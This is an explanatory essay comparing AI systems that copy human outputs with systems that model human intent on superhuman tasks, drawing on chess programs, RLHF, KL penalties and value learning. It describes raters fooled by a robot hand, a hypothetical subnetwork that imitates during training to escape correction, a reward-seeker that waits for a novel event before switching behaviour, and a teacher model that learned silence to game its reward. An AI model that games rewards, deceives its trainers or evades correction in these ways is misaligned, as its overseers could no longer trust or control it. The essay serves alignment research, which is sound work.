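# Human-like intent and human-like outputs when AI takes on superhuman tasks

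## The difference between human-like outputs and human-like intent

Developers train most AI systems on records of human activity, such as books, web pages, computer code, games and conversations. A system can learn from these records how people act, which helps it produce *human-like outputs*, meaning answers or actions that a person would plausibly have produced in the same situation. It can also learn *human intent*, which is what people are trying to achieve when they act.

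On ordinary tasks the difference rarely matters, since a competent person's answer usually achieves what the person wants reasonably well. It starts to matter on *superhuman tasks*, where no person could produce a good solution for an AI system to copy. Some people conclude that the system needs only a good model of what people want and a search strong enough to find solutions that achieve it. Others think human-like behaviour is a large part of what keeps such systems safe, or doubt that "what people want" means anything definite once solutions are beyond human understanding.

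### How a language model learns from people

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over trillions of words, most of them written by people. At each point, the training software checks which word came next and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more probable. Nobody tells the network what any of the text is for, but predicting how a letter of complaint continues is easier with some understanding of what the writer wants, so pretraining plausibly teaches something about intent as a by-product. The system's tendencies at the end of this stage are its *prior*.

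A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not much of an assistant. To make it one, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks: it gives each answer y a score r(y), and training fits the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ comes out near 1/(1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))). The language model then writes new answers, and the training software shifts it toward answers with high scores. (Developers also use rewards that need no rater, such as whether a program passes its tests.)

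Pretraining favours text that resembles what people wrote, and feedback favours text that pleases the people who look at it. Neither stage directly rewards bringing about what those people want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it was holding the ball.

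### Chess, where programmers have built both kinds of player

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a chess program trained to predict the move a human will play, whether or not it is the best one. They started from the network design of AlphaZero, which had become superhuman by playing against itself, and trained it on games between people on Lichess. They made nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, and trained each on 12 million games. The same number of self-play games, they note, is enough to take Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength. The best versions of Maia, trained on human games instead, predicted the human's actual move a little over 52% of the time, compared with at most 46% for Leela and between 33% and 41% for Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at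 the time.

Weakening a strong chess engine does not make it play like a human. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search, it played worse chess but not more human chess, and the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, which players make unintentionally. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found other human habits in Maia's play, such as favoring captures and checks over subtler moves, but did not find the reluctance to move pieces backwards that people show.

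What a chess program's training rewards matters far more here than its network design. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to predict human moves and to play strong chess. The version trained on human games predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. The version trained on engine self-play added over 100 rating points to Leela and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.

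Both kinds of program make moves that tend toward checkmate, but for different reasons. The engine's training rewards winning. Maia's training never rewarded a move for helping to win, but the people in its data were trying to win, so its moves reflect both their aim and their mistakes.

The aim also outlasts human understanding. For endings with few pieces, programmers have built tablebases, which are complete databases of perfect play. They begin with every position in which one side is already checkmated, find the positions one move earlier, and keep working backwards. If +1, 0 and −1 stand for a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move, the value of a position s is

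v(s) = max over legal moves of −v(s′),

where s′ is the position after the move. The rules fix the values at the end of the game and the formula carries them back. No person's understanding enters into it. The results can be very odd. The Dutch writer Krabbé (2006), in *An ultimate Steel King*, printed a 517-move forced win in full, and described the play in another, of 330 moves, as "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful"; in the shorter one White's knight sits on a single square for 76 moves. ChessBase's *8-piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives a later record of 584 moves. No grandmaster could say why move 200 of such a win is better than its neighbours. It is better all the same, because it leads to the win and they lead there more slowly or not at all.

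Under the ordinary rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so wins of this length count only if we ignore that rule. When analysts discovered endings that needed more than fifty moves, officials allowed exceptions for some of them but later withdrew them. So even in chess, people had to decide what they meant by a win after learning about positions they had not foreseen. But they had only a short rulebook to amend, and everyone could agree on what the amendment said.

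### A case without a rulebook

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan to reorganise the national economy over thirty years, covering taxes, ownership of firms, trade, schools and pensions. The plan runs to a hundred thousand pages, and no ministry could trace the interactions among millions of firms that it depends on.

As with the 517-move win, nobody can work out what the plan would do. The two cases differ if someone hands the government a perfectly accurate forecast. In chess, knowing that White wins on move 517 leaves nothing more to discuss. A true forecast of the economy might describe institutions that nobody has a name for yet, more security in exchange for less choice of work, and a generation that grows up liking the result because the plan shaped its schools. The citizens could know all this and still not know whether it is what they wanted. As in chess, people may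 be unable to predict the outcome, but with the economy they may also have no settled idea of what they want.

### Three ways to rank a solution

Some notation helps to keep these things apart. Let x be a task and y a possible solution.

- The *human policy*, π(y | x), is the probability that a person facing x would output y. Maia is an attempt to learn π for chess.
- *Human judgment*, J(y), is the verdict a person actually gives when shown y.
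- *Intended value*, V(y), is how well y would bring about what the person is trying to bring about.

J can be wrong about V, as it was with the robot hand. Lang and Forré give the gap a simple form. Suppose a person cares about certain features of an outcome and gives each feature ω a weight R(ω). Then

V(y) = Σ λ(y, ω) · R(ω) and J(y) = Σ ε(y, ω) · R(ω),

where λ is the extent to which the feature is really present and ε the extent to which the person believes it is. (In their own notation these are G and G_O, and J means something else.) For the robot hand, take a single feature, "the ball is in the hand", with weight 1. Then λ is 0 and ε is 1, so V is 0 and J is 1. The raters wanted the right thing and were mistaken about what had happened.

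The table applies the three measures to four economic plans. The numbers are invented, with J and V on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | π: chance that a person proposes it | J: verdict when shown it | V: intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A familiar reform, done well | 0.70 | 6 | 5 |
| B. A familiar reform with a known flaw | 0.29 | 4 | 3 |
| C. A dazzling plan with a hidden fault | 0.01 | 9 | 1 |
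| D. A strange plan that works | nearly 0 | 2 | 9 |

A system that copies people proposes plan A, while one that maximises approval proposes C, the worst of the four plans. A more powerful search makes this more likely because it finds more plans like C. Only a system that ranks plans by V proposes D, which receives a rating of 2 out of 10.

The *human evaluation limit* is the point past which no person, with the time and tools available, can tell whether a solution is good. People still give verdicts past the limit, so J exists there, but it is no longer a reliable guide to V. A superhuman task need not lie past the limit, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof that no person could find. Tools also move the limit. A club chess player with a tablebase can grade moves that a world champion could not grade without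 one, but no equivalent tool exists for economies.

The intended value V(y) of a national plan presupposes some way of combining people's wants, because the plan affects millions of people who want different things. Chess doesn't raise this problem, at least within one side.

### The argument in dispute

The case for caring about intent and not about outputs runs as follows.

1. On a superhuman task, no person would have produced a good solution. There is no good human output to copy.
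2. A prior over outputs ranks solutions by how likely a person is to produce them. It puts every good solution near zero, along with countless bad ones, and so gives no guidance on which unlikely solution to pick.
3. A model of intent, meaning whatever inside the system represents what people want, ranks solutions by what they would bring about. That ranking might extend to solutions no person would have produced.
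4. A system with a good model of intent and a strong search can therefore serve people on superhuman tasks, whether or not its outputs look human.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 fits the chess case well. In the 517-move win, Krabbé puts an exclamation mark on each of the dozens of moves that are the only ones to keep the win. Partway through that sequence, a program like Maia would still pick the move a person would most likely play, and a single mistake at one of the marked moves would lose the win.

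As a general claim, though, "no guidance" is too strong. A solution that no person would produce whole may consist of ordinary steps, so a system that stays human-like at every step can still reach it. A prior over outputs also marks some plans as bizarre or alarming, which is some guidance, though it doesn't pick out D.

The move from step 2 to step 3 came up in the comments on *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a LessWrong post about teaching human values to AI systems. One participant said that "generalising well" from human answers to moral questions could mean predicting more answers of the same kind, predicting answers to new kinds of question, or giving better answers than the people in the data, closer to what they meant. They argued that getting better at the first doesn't automatically bring the third, which often requires an explicit model of the human.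 They added that a system would count as a failure if it did exactly what a human would do. The other participant doubted that human preferences need special treatment, since machine learning uses the same algorithms whether the labels concern values or pictures of cats. That may be right about the algorithms, but π, J and V are different targets, and using the same algorithms doesn't settle which target they should fit.

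### Three questions that the argument runs together

Human intent may not always be defined past the human evaluation limit. It is in chess, because the rules define winning for every position. In the table, plan D has a number for V only because somebody made one up. For a real plan, there might be a fact about how well it serves what people want, several equally defensible answers, or none. Lang and Forré's formula does not help here, since it assumes a true feature strength λ for every outcome, including outcomes whose features the person could never work out. That assumption is reasonable for a ball in a robot hand, but much less obvious for "fairness" in an economy with unfamiliar institutions.

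Even if V is definite, the evidence people can give might not identify it. Their choices, remarks and trustworthy verdicts all come from cases within the limit of what they can judge, and many different versions of V may agree on those cases. Suppose someone who has never seen the rules of chess watches thousands of amateur games and notices that the players like giving check. The players might value checks for their own sake, or as a means to mate that they somewhat overrate. These two readings predict similar moves in most of the games, but they could imply very different moves in a 517-move win. Lang and Forré add that people may not have full access to their own weights R, so asking the players may not settle the question either.

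A system might represent V accurately but act on something else, such as J or the habits of the people it learned from. Chess provides a small example of a network that holds useful information but doesn't act on it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a later version of Maia that plays at whatever rating the user sets, in positions where it blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. Its internal states represented threats and other chess concepts about equally well at every setting, and retraining only the last layer raised its rate of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The parallel is loose, because those concepts are facts about the board rather than about what anyone wants. But a language model could represent what its users want just as well and still give the answer that a rater would have liked.

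## The case for keeping outputs close to human ones

Maia learned chess players' good sense and their mistakes by copying their moves. Some researchers think copying people is also the safest way to build powerful AI. People avoid countless harmful acts without listing them, and a system that does only what a person might do in its place would avoid most of them too. Its developers wouldn't have to work out what V is for a thirty-year economic plan, or whether V has a definite value.

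### Why a good imitator would probably not take over

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. They argue that because training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to justify every step in their account of how it would happen.

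Cohen and Hutter answer six such stories. One, which they credit to David Krueger, starts from the fact that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might conclude that the people in its data were acting optimally, and then act optimally itself, which could include seizing power to make sure X happens. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like such optimal planning, and that a learner clever enough to take over the world could tell the two apart.

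To predict people who plan, an imitator needs some ability to plan, and another concern is that this ability might come to serve goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. The imitator uses that plan to predict what a person would do next, and nothing in the system carries out any other plan the routine might compute.

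The hardest scenario to dismiss is that part of the network has goals of its own and imitates people well during training so that the training software leaves it unchanged until it can act freely. Cohen and Hutter point out that the only useful thing this part would do during training is approve the predictions of whatever part actually models people. A constant could do the same, so further training should gradually remove the deceptive part. They call this "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's design and is weaker if both parts use the same parameters.

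Critics object that nobody in history has had the powers a very advanced AI might have, so history is little guide to what a person would do with them, and some people would surely choose to rule. Defenders answer that there would be many imitators, whose abilities would grow gradually, so no single one would suddenly gain such powers. The objection still has some force, because no person has been in the situation of a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and we can only guess what a human would do there. The conclusion is also narrow, since a faithful imitator would still lie and cut corners about as often as people do.

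### Staying human-like in unfamiliar situations

Two systems can match people on every familiar case and still differ on new ones. Researchers call a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use *distribution shift*. In an online discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, another researcher argued that an AI must learn human representations, roughly the concepts people think in, to generalize as people do. This researcher accepted that narrow tasks such as Go don't require it, but argued that on broad, open-ended tasks, a well-meaning system that generalized differently would by default make some catastrophic mistake. The researcher gave image classifiers as an example. People see a photograph as a view of solid objects, while a classifier can fail to recognize the object when someone overlays a random-looking pattern.

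Christiano replied that such examples show how much unspoken knowledge people have, but not that an AI needs human representations to be safe. He agreed that AI systems will probably generalize differently from people, so he did not want safety to depend on detailed claims about how they generalize. The two disagreed mainly about how often a system that is trying to help will make a subtle mistake with catastrophic results. Christiano thought such mistakes were quite rare, and neither had measurements.

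Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that pretraining on a vast amount of human writing plausibly already gives AI systems many human-like representations. This doesn't necessarily make them think like people, because predicting people is a different task from being like them, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued.

### How an imitator can outdo the people it copies

A system that copies people can still do more than one person can. Developers can run it faster than a human thinks and run thousands of copies at once. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five further advantages.

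An AI that imitates people can outperform them, most simply because averaging removes noise. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and three people say 80, 90 and 136. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,296. The average of their answers is 102, which has a squared error of 4. An imitator that gives the average answer therefore beats all three, though it would do no better than they do if they all shared the same bias.

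An imitator can also combine the knowledge of many specialists. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, repeating the field's false beliefs. It can even connect facts that no single person knew together.

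Cunningham's fourth advantage comes from having different priors, or expectations about which patterns are likely. A model trained on astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It might still answer as an astronomer would when asked where Venus will be on a given date, but use the cycle to give a more accurate position when asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

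The last advantage is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state. They can often recognize a good summary more easily than write one. Cunningham cites a system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But this system had moved from copying what people produce (π) to pursuing what they approve of (J).

How far these advantages go depends on what "superhuman" means. An imitator can easily have a smaller error than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person. Cunningham's most demanding standard is to beat the best human answer to each question. Meeting it takes interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, since averaging and pooling experts are not enough.

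### Where copying runs out

Plan D in the earlier table, the strange plan that works, had a human probability of nearly zero. A good plan can be that unlikely if it needs many correct steps. Suppose it needs 200, and a person gets each one right nine times in ten. If the steps are independent, a person or a perfect imitator of one would get the whole plan right with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

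If someone can check each step before going on, the imitator can retry the steps that fail and finish after about 222 single-step attempts. Imitation combined with checking can therefore go very far in mathematics or programming. An economic plan can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell whether step 40 was right until the other steps have played out. Even where checking is possible, it won't help much if the task needs a step that no person would think of.

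### Copying how people generalize

Christiano proposed a way past this limit called "learning the prior". It copies how people draw conclusions from evidence, but lets the system supply far more evidence than any person could read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, by Barnes, uses photographs of dogs to explain a simplified version.

The people labelling the photographs don't know the breeds. They have one correctly labelled set, D, and want labels for a second set, D′. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D′ are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half. An ordinary neural network may well learn the second rule, though a person would find the first far more plausible.

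The method uses that human sense of plausibility as follows.

1. People judge how plausible various sets of written instructions, z, are before seeing any labels. A model learns to predict these judgments, written Prior(z).
2. People judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x, assuming that the instructions z are correct. A second model learns to predict these judgments, P(y | x, z).
3. A search looks for the instructions z* that maximize log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the labelled examples in D. During the search, people keep supplying judgments about the current candidates, so that the two models don't drift into unfamiliar territory.
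4. People receive z* and use it to label a sample of D′. A model learns to copy those labels and handles the rest of D′.

In the husky case, both rules give the same sum over D, so the choice depends on the prior. If people consider the wolf-like rule a thousand times more plausible, its total is higher by log 1000, or about 6.9. People handle the change from snow to grass, so the models only have to handle more cases of the kind they trained on.

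On a superhuman task, D might contain billions of observations and z* might be a theory nobody has thought of. The final answers would be close to what a person would say after learning from all of D. They could be very unlike anything people say now, but the reasoning behind them would still follow human standards of plausibility.

It is hard to find a suitable form for z, and Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Writing down everything a vision network knows would take an enormous text, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain neuron detects dog ears. But if the snow detector were labeled a husky detector, the note would fit D just as well, so people would have to notice from the network's structure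 that the label is implausible. Christiano later said that a competitive z would probably have to look much like the weights of a neural network, which makes it hard for people to inspect.

Even a perfect z* would mainly improve people's beliefs about facts. A government could use it to learn what plan D would do, which would bring J closer to V wherever the two differed because of ignorance. But the citizens could not learn from it whether they wanted the result.

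### A penalty for straying

Developers have a cruder but far more practical way to combine human-like behaviour with the pursuit of a goal. They train the model to earn reward, but subtract a penalty that grows as its outputs move away from those of a *base model*, usually the pretrained one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all cutting-edge language models of the time used such a penalty.

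The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If b(y) is the base model's probability for output y and q(y) is the probability after further training, then

KL(q‖b) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / b(y)).

It grows large when the new model often produces things that the base model almost never would. Training then maximizes the average reward R minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

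q(y) ∝ b(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each output's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after the update, however high its reward.

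The four economic plans show the trade-off. Suppose the base model copies people exactly and gives plan D a probability of one in a billion. If the reward is V itself and β is 1, plan A's probability is still about 95% and D's is less than one in ten million. D becomes as likely as A only when β falls to about 0.2.

Now suppose the reward is J, as it roughly is in training from human feedback. At β = 2 the penalty works well, and plan C, which looks impressive but has a hidden fault, has a probability of only about 5%. C becomes more likely than A when β falls to about 0.7, and at 0.2 it is tens of thousands of times more likely. So a penalty weak enough to allow the excellent but strange plan under a perfect reward would lead to the worst plan under a realistic one.

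However, distance from human behaviour is not harmful in itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model. When the researchers retrained the reward model to be pessimistic, the model being trained did better without the penalty, even though it ended up far from its starting point. This suggests that the penalty mostly compensates for errors in the reward. The result is weaker evidence about tasks beyond what humans can evaluate, where researchers would struggle to measure whether the pessimism had worked.

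### Why the penalty weakens in new situations

The penalty keeps a system close to the base model, which is only a prediction of what people do. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. If a new model gives the action the same small probability, it has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from people. Cohen and colleagues show that a reward-seeking system can exploit this gap in dangerous ways.

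They analyse an idealized base model, ξ, that considers every computer program that might explain human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E, which has never happened before, and then does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. The data cannot lower the longer program's weight relative to the original's, because both have made the same predictions. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

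A reward-seeking system can therefore wait for E and switch to the near-optimal behaviour at a limited cost in KL. Up to a constant factor for the units, their theorem bounds the cost by

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ),

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward to maximize, v is the score that the system aims for, and v·ξ multiplies that score by the probability ξ gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. With 30 extra bits, for instance, the behaviour would start with a share of about one in a billion, and making it certain would cost about 21 units of KL.

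The bound does not include the amount of human data. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit tight enough to be safe could therefore be loosened only extremely slowly as the data grew.

This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion probability will almost never appear if developers only run the imitator. The problem arises when they also train it to seek reward, because that training selects for rare behaviours that score well.

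The theorem makes strong assumptions. No real computer can run the idealized base model, and neural networks only loosely resemble it. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful and on the system being capable enough to find the harmful strategy. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. An automatic scorer rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL over a conversation to 10 or 20 units.

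The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the teacher had gone silent, staying silent added almost no KL. A KL budget of 10 lets the teacher always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the budget-20 teacher in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a simple, unhuman habit can develop under a fairly tight KL limit, but not that strategies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

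Their proposed remedy is a base model that keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the models' probabilities differ, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system consults a person. If the true model of the human is in the set, a system that stays close to this cautious base model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already shown that such an imitator limits the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the human in charge, and that it rapidly comes to need less consultation. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

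In the comments on Cohen and colleagues' LessWrong summary, some readers questioned how much of the problem is specific to imitation. One argued that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another suggested penalizing strangeness at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as word by word. That might catch the silent teacher, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

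Another reply in the same discussion was that rewards may provide guidance in cases where human behaviour does not. A person can sensibly reward a system for curing malaria even if no person would take many of the steps involved. Cohen and colleagues similarly concede that their own remedy, which they present as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", may rule out the best solutions because it avoids radically inhuman behaviour.

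## The case that a model of what people want is enough

Those who think a model of intent is enough base their case on the difference between wanting a result and knowing how to get it. For example, a person can want malaria cured, and recognize a cure, without knowing how to find one.

### From predicting people to serving them

The argument starts from the idea that knowing what people want helps predict what they will do, even when they fail. A comment on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the example of students working on a mathematics problem, whose mistakes are easier to predict if you know the correct answer. The commenter thought that a system predicting people's clumsy attempts to explain their values would likewise benefit from a clear representation of what they are trying to express.

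The next premise is that an aim can be stated apart from the means. "Checkmate" describes a final position without specifying the moves that lead to it. Some human aims do include the means. For example, someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't want a helicopter ride to the top. Such conditions can be added to the statement of the aim, though this makes the statement longer and easier to get wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, so a ranking of outcomes may be a poor way to state an aim.

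If a system does have the aim, a stronger search can serve it with means that no person would find. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts this with imitation, which at best matches human performance. (Cunningham's averaging and pooling give imitators a little more room than that.) The model of intent doesn't have to be perfect either. Wentworth points out in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that if a model V̂ is never wrong about the intended value V by more than ε, the solution it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Write ŷ for the solution the search picks and y* for the truly best one. Then

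V(ŷ) ≥ V̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ V̂(y*) − ε ≥ V(y*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because ŷ has the highest score under V̂. With the four economic plans, choosing by a model that is off by at most 1 point guarantees a plan worth at least 7, and only plan D, the strange plan that works, is worth that much. Human approval is off by 8 points on plan C, the dazzling one with a hidden fault, so choosing by approval gives no such guarantee.

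The error has to be small everywhere, including on solutions unlike any that people have considered, because a strong search will reach them. Wentworth's example is the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight, it made big useless lumps of metal.

To conclude from these premises that outputs need not be human-like, we must also assume that the system acts on its model of intent. This fourth premise is the weakest.

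### Children who finish what an adult started

People separate aims from behaviour very early in life. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. He made five objects the children could not have seen before, such as a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a box whose button was pressed with a stick.

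Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform the intended act three times with each object. Another group watched him try and fail three times and never saw the finished act. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or the stick landed beside the button. Of the two control groups, one received the objects without a demonstration and the other watched the adult handle them with no apparent goal. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

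The children who had seen only failures averaged 4.00 of the five acts, compared with 3.80 for those who had seen the acts succeed, a difference too small to matter. The control group that saw no demonstration averaged 1.20, and the one that saw the aimless handling averaged 1.00. Trial and error doesn't explain the result, since the children who saw failures took about five seconds to produce an act and those who saw successes took about four. Children this age do copy movements when they see no aim behind them. Nine of the ten in the aimless-handling group reproduced at least one of the adult's arbitrary motions.

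Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more children. Half watched a person fail to pull it apart, and half watched a mechanical device whose pincers made the same movements and slipped off the same way. Afterwards, 60% of the children who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10% of those who had watched the device did.

So a learner can recover an aim from behaviour that never achieves it, and then do better than the person it observed. The parallel with AI has limits. The children had human bodies and interests, which presumably narrowed down the aims that occurred to them. Also, the adult was an experimenter pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart, so the children found the aim that best explained his movements rather than the aim he had.

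### Programs that outplay their demonstrators

Any adult can pull a toy apart, so a stricter test is whether a learner can infer an aim from poor performances and then do far better than any of them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from behaviour, had struggled to do this. These methods usually looked for a goal under which the demonstrations were nearly the best possible, so a system that pursued the goal ended up about as good as the demonstrator.

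*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains a network to score each moment of play so that better demonstrations have higher totals. It fits these totals to the rankings with the same formula that a reward model uses for raters' picks. A game-playing program then learns by trial and error to maximize the score.

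The demonstrators in the main experiment were programs that the researchers had only partly trained. They played 12 full games of each of eight Atari video games, and the researchers hid the on-screen score and the number of lives from the network. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX and with a method that imitates the demonstrator directly. Results for both methods are from the best of three training runs.

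| Game | Best demonstration | Direct imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In a separate test with demonstrations from human novices, it beat the best one in three of five games. Its Q*bert player found a repeatable way to score by getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

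In Pong, however, the learned score rewarded long rallies more than winning, and in Hero the program scored nothing. Even in Q*bert, the learned score tracked the real one poorly, so some of that success looks like luck.

The rankings also came from the games' true scores, which are V in the terms used earlier, so the network only had to learn why some demonstrations were better than others. Brown and colleagues also tried rankings from online workers who watched pairs of videos. Between 63% and 88% of the workers' comparisons were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

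T-REX is an outdated way to play Atari games, but developers still train the reward models behind chatbots on comparisons. Chatbots have no true score to check those models against, and past the human evaluation limit, the raters' mistakes may all lean the same way. T-REX supports the claim that a system can infer an aim from ranked failures when the ranking reflects that aim, but it doesn't show where to get such a ranking for an economic plan.

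### "Alignment by default"

The text used to train a language model gives far more information about what people want than a dozen video games do. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is the fullest early statement of the idea that ordinary training on such text might produce a usable concept of human values, and that rough feedback might then be enough to make a system act on it.

The post distinguishes having information about values from having it in usable form. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained to predict often have a simple internal representation of "tree", such as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth argued that this happens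 because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes what is relevant at a distance, and a network too small to track every molecule has to rely on such summaries. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

Some experimental work suggests that human-like concepts make values easier to learn. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* trained agents to choose between described actions, with rewards based on human judgments. Human-like representations helped the agents learn ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and explore safely while learning. A system might therefore need human-like concepts even if its outputs don't have to be human-like.

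The second half of Wentworth's argument concerns feedback data, which is only a stand-in for what people want. A system given plenty of clean data fits it best by modelling the people who produced it, including their mistakes. Wentworth suggested that bad data might work better, because if the labels are too noisy to reveal how the raters go wrong, the easiest way to fit them is to reuse the network's existing concept of human values.

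Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose raters label 1,000 answers as good or bad, and make a predictable mistake on 50 of them. The explanation "these labels track what people want" takes 10 bits to specify, since the concept already exists. The explanation "these labels track what the raters approve of" takes 30 bits more. A learner that prefers simple explanations will adopt the longer one once the evidence for it exceeds 30 bits. If random slips reverse a fraction ε of the labels, each of the 50 telling labels provides on average

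(1 − 2ε) · log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits.

At ε = 0.1, each label that distinguishes the two explanations provides about 2.5 bits, for a total of 127, and the learner models the raters. At ε = 0.4, each provides about 0.12 bits, for a total of 6, and the learner keeps the concept of what people want. At ε = 0.49, the labels carry so little information that neither explanation beats treating them as random. The learner therefore keeps the concept only if ε falls within a window, which Wentworth warned might not exist. More data narrows this window. With 10,000 labels of the same kind and ε = 0.4, the distinguishing labels provide 58 bits in total, and the learner switches to modelling the raters.

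Wentworth put the chance of this second step at 10 to 20%, given a simple representation of values. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7 to 14%, and he put the overall chance at about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only looks right, because developers who keep whatever seems to work are selecting for appearances. But he considered success a best case, because the system would pursue the values themselves and could help design its successors without errors growing from one to the next.

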